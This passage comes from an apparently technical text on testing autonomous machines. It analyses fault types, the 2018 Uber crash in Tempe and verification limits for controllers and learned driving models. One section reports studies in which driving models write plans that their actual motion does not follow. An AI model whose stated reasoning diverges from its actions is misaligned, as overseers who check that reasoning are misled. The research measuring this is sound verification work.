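Sparrow and colleagues derive five kinds of fault from their three stages of perception, reasoning and selection, and the world model that all three use. In the table, the fuel reading comes from the earlier example of the aircraft carrying blood, and the car that keeps its speed is hypothetical. The other examples come from Sparrow and colleagues.

| Fault | Definition | Example | What to record |
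|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed perception | The software misinterprets its sensor data. | A car classifies a pedestrian as a plastic bag. | The sensor data, and how the world model changes in response |
| Poor reasoning | The software interprets the data correctly but draws a wrong conclusion. | A car detects a pedestrian but wrongly predicts that she will be out of its way. | The world model and each prediction, with times |
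| Bad choice | The software's understanding is complete and correct, but its action does not fit the mission's goals and priorities. | A car predicts a collision and keeps its speed to save time. | The options, their ranking and the command issued |
| Incorrect world model | The contents contradict the facts. | An aircraft with 30 litres of fuel has 8 in its world model. | The contents, and an independent measurement of the facts |
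| Incomplete world model | The contents are true but insufficient for a good decision, however good the software is. | A car brakes badly on ice because it has no information about temperature. | The contents, and trials in which testers add the missing information |

The categories overlap because flawed perception usually produces an incorrect world model. But a broken sensor can also make the world model incorrect, and then improving the perception software may not help.

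An incomplete world model is harder to detect than an incorrect one, because a tester who compares its contents with the facts finds no error. The information may also be present but too coarse. Sparrow and colleagues point out that data showing it has rained in the past week is less useful to a car than data showing it has been raining for half an hour. They advise looking for missing kinds of information early in development, because the fix may be an extra sensor.

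Testers must also determine which errors matter. A car that classifies a cow as a horse has an incorrect world model, but the error is harmless if the car brakes for both. A machine's world model may be very different from a person's understanding of the same scene, and whether it is adequate depends on the mission. Testers therefore must know what the later stages need before they can decide whether perception has failed.

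Identifying the stage that failed does not identify the cause. An image classifier trained to recognise cats using pictures of only house cats and tigers will probably do badly with cougars. Sparrow and colleagues note that this is neither a design error nor a bug in the code, so a programmer could read every line without finding the problem.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo XC90, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

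Sparrow and colleagues published their scheme three months later, when they could only speculate about the cause. The software's perception might have been flawed, so that it misidentified the woman or misjudged where she was. Its reasoning might have been poor, so that it predicted she would be out of the way. Or it might have identified the danger correctly but left the response to the operator because it raised so many false alarms. They wrote that investigators would need the car's world model from before, during and after the crash to determine which explanation was right.

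The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, got that record from Uber. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
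|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
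| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around her; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The changing labels were so harmful because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. After each change, it had no record that the woman had been moving. If it labelled her "other", it treated her as stationary. If it labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough, it assumed that she would travel along her lane like other traffic. It did not predict in either case that she would cross in front of the car.

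### Which stages failed

The radar detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away, and the car's log showed no sensor or system failure.

Perception failed, because the software never classified the woman walking across the road as a pedestrian. The software also mispredicted her path, but engineers could disagree about how to classify that error. It could be poor reasoning, because the software concluded that she would stay where she was. It could be an incomplete world model, because the software had discarded the positions it needed to predict her path. Or it could be a result of the perception failure, because the software might have predicted her path from her observed movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

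Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's history after reclassifying it and allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. But Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation cannot settle the three engineers' argument.

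By 1.2 seconds before impact, the world model had a bicycle directly in the car's path, which was close enough to the truth to justify braking. But Uber's designers, worried about violent braking for false alarms, had restricted the software's choice of action. In an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If braking within the designers' limits could not prevent the collision after that second, the software would only slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

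This was a bad choice by the standard of protecting pedestrians, but the software did what its designers intended. Sparrow and colleagues sort shortcomings into those that users must endure, those that designers can reduce only by making something else worse, and those that designers can simply fix. Uber had treated the one-second delay as a trade-off to limit false alarms. After the crash it removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, which suggests that the delay was fixable without a trade-off. But Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this result does not show what would happen at 45 mph.

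The brakes were not at fault. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the woman when the one-second delay began. It was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, so stopping in time required a steady deceleration of

v²/2d = 19.3²/(2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 metres per second squared.

Tempe's police found that the car could brake at about 9.0 m/s² on that road, so it could barely have stopped in time, and only if the brakes had taken full effect instantly. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s².

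Volvo's own emergency braking system provides better evidence. Uber had switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the situation on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed substantially. The car could avoid the collision or slow substantially when a different system decided when to brake, just as the helicopter could land at sites TALOS had rejected when a safety pilot took over.

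Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. Even if it had started braking within that limit as soon as it recognised the emergency, the car would still have hit the woman at between 30 and 35 mph. The more important failure was that the software took 4.4 seconds from first detecting her to recognise an emergency.

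The NTSB formally found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. That failure falls outside all of these stages. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing causes. Whether the operator counts as part of the system therefore affects the diagnosis. Sparrow and colleagues allow for faults in the division of work between a person and a machine. Uber's arrangement fits that description because the operator was responsible for handling emergencies, but the software did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact.

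The Tempe evidence therefore clearly places the failure on the decision side of the split, but how to label each part of the decision remains disputed. For an engineer choosing what to repair, these disputes matter less than they seem to, because Uber could correct the classification, the lost history and the braking rule without first agreeing on which was the cause.

### Wrong requirements and wrong assumptions about the world

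Sometimes every stage works as its designers intended and the result is still bad. In that case, the requirements or the designers' model of the environment was wrong, and a proof can fail to reveal either error.

Hollander (2025), in *spec bugs*, defines a spec bug as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". He suggests, without measurements, that spec bugs may be the biggest killer in AI-based autonomy. Hollander works for Foretellix, which sells tools for testing automated vehicles.

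Engineers can tell a wrong assumption from a wrong requirement by asking whether the failure would still have happened if the world had matched their model. Suppose they require a delivery robot never to touch a pedestrian, and assume that pedestrians move no faster than two metres per second. If the robot hits a runner, the assumption is at fault, because the robot would have been safe in a world without runners. If the robot stops a centimetre from people's legs and frightens them, the requirement is at fault, because people would object even if nobody ran.

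A wrong requirement and a wrong assumption need different repairs. Engineers have to rewrite a wrong requirement and may have to redo the decision check from the beginning. If an assumption is wrong, they can keep the requirement but have to test a wider range of situations. Engineers who mistake the first problem for the second may add runners to the simulator without changing the requirement that lets the robot stop a centimetre from people's legs.

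This test gives no clear answer for Tempe. Uber's software did not consider that pedestrians might set out to cross away from a crosswalk. That would have been harmless if everyone used crosswalks, so the model of the environment seems to be at fault. But Uber knew that some pedestrians don't use them. It trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely. Uber had left this hazard to the operator. On that reading, the designers' false assumption was that the operator would be watching the road. One could also argue that a car for city streets should have been required to handle such pedestrians by itself, and that the missing requirement was a spec bug.

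A decision check may catch neither error. If the testers take their pass criteria from the same requirements and their scenarios from the same assumptions, the system will pass. They need some evidence that doesn't depend on those requirements or assumptions, such as results from road trials or reports from people who know the streets.

### What the system has to record

The NTSB could reconstruct the crash because Uber's car had recorded how it classified the woman and where it predicted she would go. Many machines don't keep such a record. Porter and colleagues devote a section of their 2020 roadmap for testing military autonomy to this problem.

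As the earlier table of four outcomes shows, testers cannot judge a decision by its outcome alone. When a failure surprises them, they need to know whether a good policy met an unusual case or the policy was bad from the start. If they cannot tell, they may be tempted to train the system on more data. Porter and colleagues warn that this may not fix the fault and may spoil behaviour that was sound.

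Tracing a failure requires, at minimum, a record of the system's inputs and what it did in response. Porter and colleagues reject having people write this down, because the work would overwhelm the testers and their notes would leave out too much. Two scenes that a person would describe in the same words may be different inputs to the software, so a tester who recreated a scene from notes might not get the same behaviour. The system has to record its own data, preferably including what each internal stage passed to the next.

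Testers can use that internal record to rule out stages. Porter and colleagues separate setting goals, interpreting the situation and choosing the next action. They observe that assessing the choice of action mostly means showing that the other two stages did not cause the bad outcome. In Tempe, for example, nobody could fairly blame the action chosen 3 seconds before impact, because the world model then contained nothing in the car's path.

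Storage limits how much a system can keep. Suppose a car has 11 cameras, each producing 30 images of 2 megabytes every second. Recording them all takes 660 megabytes a second, or about 2.4 terabytes an hour. A log of 200 objects in the world model, at 100 bytes each and ten times a second, takes only 0.72 gigabytes an hour. The log shows what the software acted on, but testers also need the images to determine whether perception was at fault. The car could keep only the images from the minute before each collision or emergency stop, but it would then lose the images of bad decisions that happened to end well.

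Porter and colleagues recommend recording many quantities early in testing, then cutting the list once testers have learned which ones matter. The equipment should let testers add channels again after an update or an accident. They also want the military's formal requirements to include recording from the start, along with secure ways to transmit and store the data. An enemy who gained access to the records might work out how the system makes decisions, or alter the records to corrupt its later training.

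### When there are no stages to record

Some systems have no separate perception, reasoning and selection, as Sparrow and colleagues concede. They add that people often don't either, and keep the terms "for illustrative purposes". The scheme is therefore a guide to the questions an investigator should ask, but some machines will lack the parts needed to answer them.

Porter and colleagues acknowledge that in a neural network without such stages, it is unclear what to record beyond the inputs and output, because nobody knows which intermediate values matter or what they mean.

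For a network of this kind, investigators mostly can't make the scheme's finer distinctions, but they can often still separate the decision from its execution. The network outputs a command, and a recorder can store that command alongside the movement that followed. If the network commanded full braking and the car barely slowed, investigators should examine the brakes, the road surface and everything else between the command and the wheels. If it commanded no braking, the brakes did not cause the failure, but investigators may never learn whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected her and still did not brake.

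## Where deciding and acting cannot be separated

A recorder placed between a neural network and the brakes can show which of them failed, but that isn't enough to satisfy Premise 1, which requires that testers be able to identify a decision apart from its execution and judge it. Premise 4 requires that deciding and executing not affect each other. Some machines don't meet Premise 1, and almost none fully meet Premise 4.

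People who verify robots often assume that deciding and acting can be separated. Dixon (2020), in *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, explicitly assumes that the robot has one layer for high-level decisions and another for low-level control. The proofs about satellites and vehicle platoons also rely on that design, so they provide no evidence about machines built differently.

### Reactive controllers

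Lecture slides from Pomona College contrast two ways of building a robot. A sense-plan-act robot, such as Shakey from 1968 or the early Mars rovers, builds a model of its surroundings, makes a plan, and then carries it out. A reactive robot goes straight from sensing to acting and uses only its current sensor readings.

Suppose a small reactive robot has a distance sensor on each side of its front. As an object gets closer to one sensor, the wheel on the opposite side slows down. A chair on the left slows the right wheel, so the robot turns right and misses the chair. But the robot never selects "go round the chair" from a list of options, so a tester who read the whole program would find no line that makes this decision.

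The best reply is to treat each pair of wheel speeds as the decision. If each sensor has 256 levels, there are 65,536 possible pairs of readings. Testers could disconnect the motors, feed in every pair at 100 a second, and record all the commands in 11 minutes, which is a more complete check than most planners get.

The commands are hard to judge. Suppose one pair of readings produces 0.31 metres per second for the left wheel and 0.27 for the right. Nobody can tell whether those speeds are correct without working out where the robot will be a few seconds later, which depends on the wheels and the floor. Testers can call these commands a decision, as premise 1 requires, but they lack the standard that premise 2 requires for judging it before they know its effects.

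Engineers can still check the controller and its surroundings together. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) describes model checking as a widely used way to verify reactive systems. To show that a robot avoids chairs, the model has to include the chairs and the robot's motion, which Dennis and colleagues deliberately left out of their proofs about agents. For a simple machine, such as a robot with two sensors, that model can be small and ordinary testing also works well, so being unable to verify decisions separately is only a minor disadvantage.

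### From camera images to motion

The same objection is much more serious for large learned systems. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) defines end-to-end driving as a single policy that turns camera images, the car's state and history, and navigation commands directly into a path and low-level controls. Many recent systems of this type are vision-language-action models, which *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) describes as mapping images and instructions in ordinary language directly to actions a robot can execute. Testers cannot try every possible image the way they could try every pair of distance readings.

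However, many of these driving models output a path instead of motor commands. The path might be six points that the car should pass through over the next three seconds. An ordinary controller then drives the car along it. A path, unlike a pair of wheel speeds, covers enough time for testers to check whether the car would hit anything. They can separately check whether the car can follow the path.

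However, a path does not reveal the reasons for it. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching a junction with a green light, a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked car on the right. The car should drive on because the light is green. The pedestrian would affect its path only by stepping out, and the parked car is irrelevant. A model that has taken all this into account would produce the same path as one that simply keeps going as before. A tester would approve both and would not see the difference until a pedestrian stepped out.

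Developers have therefore trained models to write out their reasoning before producing a path. If the path depended on the text, testers could inspect the text the way they inspect a rational agent's beliefs and plans, and premise 1 would hold again.

### Whether the motion follows the stated plan

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested this dependence by removing or changing parts of what a model uses. They trained versions of a vision-language model on about 50,000 samples of recorded human driving. Some versions wrote out their reasoning, and some did not. The researchers then scored each version's driving in simulation over three seconds, with other road users following their recorded movements. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

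| What the model used | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, the car's state, history and route, and written reasoning | 92.4 |
| The same, without written reasoning | 92.6 |
| Only the car's state, history and route | 92.5 |
| Images and written reasoning, without the car's state, history or route | 79.2 |
| Everything, but with the written decision replaced by an incompatible one | 92.2 |

The last row is the most direct test of premise 1. The researchers replaced the decision in the model's text with one from a different driving scene, and the model planned almost as well as before. In another test, they reversed the sideways part of the car's recorded movement. The model's text still supported the correct turn, but its planned path went the other way. Song and colleagues found this contradiction in every sample they inspected.

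The table also gives reason to doubt the test. A model without images scored as well as one with them, although it had no information about traffic lights or pedestrians. Over three seconds, traffic mostly continues as it was, so a model can score well by extending the vehicle's recent movement. Reasoning might matter more in situations where that does not work.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, looked for such situations. They collected 1,000 scenarios over two years, including road closures, accidents, roadworks and bad weather. For each of ten models, they used a classifier to extract the steering and speed changes described in the model's text, then compared them with the path it planned. A model might write that it will slow down and steer slightly left around a closed part of its lane, then plan a straight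 path at constant speed.

Depending on the model, the path included all the actions in the text in only 3 to 50 per cent of scenarios. This measure is strict, since one mismatch among four actions counts as a failure. On average, 50 to 77 per cent of individual actions matched. The classifier is unlikely to have caused most of the mismatches, because in a separate test it almost always recognised reworded descriptions of the same action.

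Here too, removing the reasoning made little difference. In Wagner and colleagues' tests of four models, planning scores changed by less than 0.2 points, and three of the models scored slightly better without the reasoning. An expert's actions, run through a simple model of the car's motion, scored 5.93 on the same scale.

Chembu and colleagues compared how well models answered questions with how accurately they planned paths. They put 7,285 questions to 13 models about what was influencing the car and what would happen if the scene were different. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, where guessing would give 45.8 per cent. UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate paths, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions. When a question described a change to the scene, its path error rose to 2.90 metres.

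Across all 13 models, the correlation between path error and answers was −0.1. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so this result is weaker evidence than the tests that change a model's text. In one such test, Chembu and colleagues gave a model called Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasoning and its path stayed the same, but they used only one scene.

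The evidence from altering or removing text is fairly consistent. For most of the models tested, a tester can't verify the motion by approving the written plan. These models may still make a decision internally, but testers would have to find it before they could check it.

### Making the motion follow the plan

Engineers can connect a model's stated decision to the car's path themselves. Wagner and colleagues used simple equations of vehicle motion to compute a path from the actions described in each model's text, instead of using the path the model had produced. The text then becomes the decision, because nothing else determines where the car goes. This improved the planning score of eight of the ten models. When the text and the original path disagreed, the text usually described the better action.

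The two exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, which had been the best planners. Alpamayo 2's original path matched its text completely in only 14 per cent of scenarios, and forcing it to follow the text reduced its score from 5.06 to 4.69. *ChainFlow-VLA* (2026) gives a reason to expect this kind of loss. When a language model sends a driving model only high-level guidance, that guidance is an information bottleneck that limits how finely the system can adjust the path. For example, "Slow down and steer slightly left" doesn't specify exactly how much to slow down or steer.

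But the loss may be worth accepting, because even at 4.69, Alpamayo 2 did at least as well as every other model in the comparison, with or without the forced match. A developer could therefore have one of the best planners and still get a plan that testers can read. The tests did not simulate how other road users would respond, though, so they cannot show how the loss would affect a whole journey.

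Another approach is to keep the model's own actions but run only those that match its plan. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) developed this for robot arms in *Do What You Say*. In one example, a robot that has to put soup and butter in a basket writes that it will pick up the soup, then grasps the cream cheese. The text plans were correct for every familiar task in one test, and most failures came from the part of the model that generates movements.

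Their system works in three steps:

1. It generates several possible sequences of movements for the current step of the plan.
2. It simulates the result of each sequence.
3. A separate vision-language model compares the results with the plan and selects the closest match, which the robot then executes.

If each sequence had an independent 60 per cent chance of matching the plan, the chance that at least one of five matched would be 99 per cent, but sequences from the same model may share a mistake. Wu and colleagues report an 8 per cent improvement in task success on familiar tasks, and up to 15 per cent over earlier methods when the robot had to combine skills in new ways. However, they tested the robot in a simulator and used parallel copies of that simulator to predict outcomes. Predictions would be less accurate in a real kitchen, and testers would also have to verify the model that judges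 whether a sequence matches the plan.

A third approach is to make the plan simpler. *WorkDrive* (2026) describes a model for roadworks that writes its reasoning, selects one of five steering actions, from "sharp steer left" to "sharp steer right", and then produces a path. Testers can check a choice among five actions much more easily than a paragraph of text. But none of the five actions concerns speed, so testers could not tell from the selected action whether the model had decided to brake. Developers would also have to show that the path follows the selected action.

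Other intermediate outputs are harder to use. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* replaces written reasoning with vectors, which are lists of numbers, because they are more efficient and match the driving actions better. That may strengthen the link between reasoning and motion, but testers cannot read the vectors. Some robot models predict future camera images instead. *FlowVLA* (2025) reports that a standard method produced coherent-looking images that showed the robot doing something other than what its instructions required. Convincing predicted images are therefore no better as evidence than a convincing written plan.

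### When the right decision depends on the brakes

Premise 4 can fail even when testers can see the decision clearly. In *Homework 2*, a robotics exercise from the University of Illinois, students must find the best speed for a robot whose sensor detects a cliff one inch ahead. The robot takes at most 0.2 seconds to stop after detecting the cliff, so it is safe at up to five inches per second. The exercise can have a single answer because it treats the stopping time as fixed.

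On real floors, stopping distance varies. Suppose a robot detects an edge 0.5 metres ahead and takes 0.2 seconds to begin braking. Its decision logic selects a speed of 0.7 metres per second. The rotorcraft's braking formula, without the allowance for position error, gives these stopping distances on two floors:

| Floor | Deceleration | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Result |
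|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber | 1 m/s² | 0.14 m | 0.245 m | 0.385 m | Stops 11.5 cm before the edge |
| Polished | 0.5 m/s² | 0.14 m | 0.49 m | 0.63 m | Goes over the edge |

The decision to travel at 0.7 metres per second is right on only one of the two floors. Nobody can check the decision logic properly without knowing how well the robot brakes. Checking the decision logic first, as is usual, therefore doesn't work for this robot unless someone supplies the braking figure.

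Judging a decision by the evidence available still requires an assumption about what the robot can physically do. If a robot cannot sense what kind of floor it is on, its decision may not be at fault when it goes over the edge. But its designers still need an estimate of how well it brakes to work out which speed was reasonable.

The best reply is to agree on a minimum braking rate in advance. Evaluators would judge the robot's decisions on the assumption that it can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared or better, and they would have to confirm in the mission check that it can. At 0.6 metres per second, the robot would stop within 0.48 metres on the polished floor and 0.30 metres on rubber, so the same decision would be correct on both. The drawback is that the robot would travel more slowly than it needs to on rubber, where 0.8 metres per second is safe. It would take 500 seconds to cover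 a 300-metre rubber corridor instead of 375, a third longer.

The robot could avoid that drawback by braking briefly now and then to measure its grip. The decision check would test whether the robot selects the right speed for each measurement, and the mission check would test whether the measurements are accurate. But if the rubber ended just after a measurement, the robot would reach the polished floor with the wrong grip measurement.

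Some systems consider capability when they choose what to do. Wang and colleagues describe SayCan, in which a language model chooses among skills that a robot can perform. SayCan scores each skill on its relevance to the instruction and on its feasibility. Feasibility matters because a relevant skill is useless if the robot can't perform it. But a tester can't judge whether SayCan selected the right skill without accurate feasibility scores, which depend on how well the robot performs.

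The other half of premise 4, that the ability to act does not depend on how the machine decided, can also fail. Suppose a new planner takes 0.4 seconds to respond to the edge instead of 0.2. At 0.7 metres per second on rubber, the robot travels 0.28 + 0.245, or 0.525 metres, and goes over. The brakes have not changed, and the planner still gives the same order. Wang and colleagues point out that the effect of a delay depends partly on what the planner controls. If it selects a whole skill, such as "stop at the edge", a faster controller can handle the details. If it issues successive motion commands, every delay affects the motion. Engineers can set a deadline and make the robot brake automatically if the planner misses it, then test the timing on the robot's own computer.

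An action can also change what the machine is able to do next. When a spacecraft's robot arm captures a satellite, the combined mass moves differently, so a command that was correct before the capture may be wrong afterward.

Premise 4 is therefore false as written. A more defensible, weaker premise is that decisions and execution may affect each other, but only through a short list of quantities that both checks use, such as deceleration and response time. This works for the cliff robot because two numbers describe nearly everything about its brakes that is relevant to its decisions. It works less well when the list is long or the numbers change faster than the machine can measure them.

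### Errors over many decisions

The formula for combining the two checks assumed one decision per flight, but most machines make many. If each decision has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that 1,000 in a row are all correct is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent. To raise this to 95 per cent, the machine would have to err no more than about once in 19,500 decisions.

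These figures assume that errors are independent. Suppose instead that a machine makes no errors on 98 per cent of missions, but gets 5 per cent of its decisions wrong on the other 2 per cent, perhaps because of fog. It makes about 50 errors on each of those foggy missions. Its average is still one error in 1,000 decisions, but at least 98 per cent of its missions are free of errors, instead of 37 per cent. Testers who know only the average error rate therefore cannot work out how many missions will go well.

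An error also does not always ruin a mission. A car that drifts slightly to the left can steer back a moment later. To recover, the machine must still decide well after it has made a mistake, and learned systems are often weak at this.

Many learned policies are first trained by behaviour cloning, in which developers record what an expert does in each situation and train the policy to do the same. The policy learns only from situations the expert reached. If a car learns from people who stay in the middle of their lane and then drifts 30 centimetres to one side, it has few or no examples of how to return. It may steer badly, drift further, and reach positions even less like those in its training data.

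Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how serious this can become. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states their result for a mission of H steps, in which the policy has a chance ε of choosing a different action from the expert. Up to a constant factor, the policy's total performance can fall short of the expert's by as much as

min(H, εH²).

The square arises because a longer mission gives the policy more chances to make its first error and leaves more steps to go wrong afterwards. The probability that the first error occurs at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the policy never recovers, it loses that step and all later ones, for a total of H − t + 1. Weighting each loss by its probability and summing over t gives the last column below, with ε at 0.001.

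| Steps in the mission | Average number of errors if they are independent | Average steps lost if the policy never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Doubling the mission from 100 to 200 steps doubles the number of independent errors but almost quadruples the loss for a policy that cannot recover from an error. The growth slows on very long missions because the loss cannot exceed the number of steps.

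Later methods train the policy on its own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced one of them, DAgger. The developers let the policy act, record the situations it reaches, ask the expert what to do in each, add the answers to the training data, and train again. After several rounds, the data include examples of how to get back on course. The number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the mission instead of its square. If the policy in the table needed five steps to recover from each error, it would lose about five of its 1,000 steps on average instead of 368. The paper reports tests of DAgger on steering in a racing game and on playing Super Mario Bros.

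DAgger helps only if the machine can recover from its mistakes. An expert can show a car how to return to its lane, but can't help a robot that has gone over a cliff. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, querying the expert gives no improvement over behaviour cloning.

This result is a problem for the decision check as well as for training. Testers who take test situations from recordings of good drivers may find that the policy is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but the policy's own actions will lead it into situations that are not in the recordings. Poor execution does the same, since loose steering can put a car 30 centimetres off course even if every decision was right. The situations testers should use to judge decisions therefore depend partly on how the machine moves, which premise 4 does not allow for.

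Testers can let the policy control a simulated vehicle and judge its decisions wherever it ends up. They can also start some runs with the vehicle off course. Both methods are more informative than scoring single paths against recordings. Wagner and colleagues compared two such scores with results from a full driving simulation. A path's average distance from the expert's path correlated at −0.45 with the simulation result, and their own score, which accepts several good manoeuvres, correlated at 0.59. Even the better score would leave most of the variation in driving performance unexplained.

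### Correct choices that never finish

A machine can make a series of acceptable decisions, carry each one out perfectly, and still accomplish nothing. Suppose a cleaning robot has two rules: return to the dock when the battery is below 20 per cent, and otherwise clean. It returns at 19 per cent, charges to 20, sets off for the dirty room, drops to 19 on the way and turns back. It keeps repeating this cycle and never cleans the room.

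Whether the decision check catches this depends on the standard of correctness. A tester who judges each decision by the rules will pass them all, since none breaks a rule. A tester who asks whether another action would serve the robot's goals better would object to its leaving the dock at 20 per cent, but only after thinking several steps ahead. A simple fix is to keep the robot on the dock until it reaches, say, 80 per cent.

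*Specifying Failure and Progress Conditions in a Behavior-Based Robot Programming System* (Kabanza and Ben Lamine, 2004) describes how programmers often build a robot from several simple behaviours that run at the same time. The combination can produce interactions that nobody can debug by examining each behaviour separately. In the cleaning robot, for example, the cleaning rule and the charging rule each work well alone.

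Testers can look for such loops by adding a requirement about progress, such as "if the room is dirty, it will eventually be clean". This is usually a better way to find the fault than testing every possible sequence, which would take far too many runs. If the model includes the battery, a model checker would find the endless trips as a counterexample. But the battery belongs to the mission check, and a model of the decision logic alone might leave it out.

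Machines can end up waiting for each other forever. Suppose two hospital robots meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass, and each follows the rule "wait while something is in the way". Neither can safely move forward, so waiting is correct for both, and neither ever moves. This is a deadlock, like the one that stopped Remote Agent. A tester who checked one robot against a person or a trolley would never see it, because the person would step aside and somebody would move the trolley.

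One remedy is for each robot to wait a random whole number of seconds, from one to ten, before reversing out of the corridor. The robot with the shorter wait leaves first, and the other can go ahead. They conflict only if they pick the same number, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening once and a 0.1 per cent chance of happening three times in a row. To verify the remedy, testers have to check both robots together, as the platoon researchers did when they modelled several vehicles at once.

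### Other machines and people

Having many copies of a machine can also change whether a decision is right. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) warns that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same ways, possibly at the same time. Suppose 200 driverless taxis serve a city, and each has a 1 per cent chance of stopping because it misreads a new roadworks sign. If the errors were independent, about two taxis would stop, and the rest could drive around them. If all the taxis run the same software and meet the same sign, they may all stop and block the road. A mission check on one taxi in ordinary traffic would not reveal this risk.

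People respond to how a machine carries out a decision as well as to the decision itself. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second decides to stop for a woman waiting at a crossing 40 metres ahead. It could brake immediately at 1.25 metres per second squared, or wait until it is 8.3 metres away and brake at 6 metres per second squared. Either way, it stops at the crossing. But in the first case she can see it slowing and knows it will probably let her cross. In the second, she sees a car approaching at full speed, so she stays on the kerb or jumps back. If the car then takes her hesitation as a sign that she does not want to cross, it may drive off just as she steps out.

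A decision check that recorded only "stop for the pedestrian" would pass both versions, and so would a mission check that measured only where the car stopped. Testers can address this, as with the cliff robot, by specifying the decision in more detail. Both checks can use the requirement "stop for the pedestrian, braking early enough for her to see it." Testers need trials with real people to find out how early that is, because simulated pedestrians will respond only as their programmers expected. A run-time monitor that measures only the distance to the pedestrian will not detect that she is confused.

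### What testers can still check

The failures of premises 1 and 4 leave different checks available:

| Kind of system | Which premise fails | What check remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive controller with a few simple sensors | Premise 1: no separate decision that testers can judge | Record the command for every input, and test or model check the controller together with its surroundings. |
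| End-to-end model that outputs only a path | Premise 1 in part: testers can see the choice but not the reasons for it | Check the path for hazards, check separately that the vehicle can follow it, and change one fact in the scene at a time to see whether the path changes. |
| Model that writes a plan before moving | Premise 1, unless the motion follows the plan | Replace the plan with a contradictory one and see whether the motion changes. If it does not, test the motion directly. |
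| Model whose written plan an ordinary controller carries out | Neither, if the plan includes enough detail | Do both checks separately. |
| Machine working near its physical limits, such as the cliff robot | Premise 4: the right choice depends on its capability | Check decisions against an agreed worst case, and show by testing that the machine always does at least that well. |
| Machine whose planner sends a stream of motion commands | Premise 4: slow decisions spoil the execution | Measure the timing on the machine's own computer, and test what it does when the planner misses a deadline. |
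| Learned policy that makes many decisions in a row | Premise 4: its actions determine which situations it meets | Let it control a simulated vehicle, start some runs off course, and measure how often it recovers. |
| Machines that share space with other machines or people | Premise 4: others respond to how the machine acts | Model several machines together, add requirements about progress, and run trials with people. |
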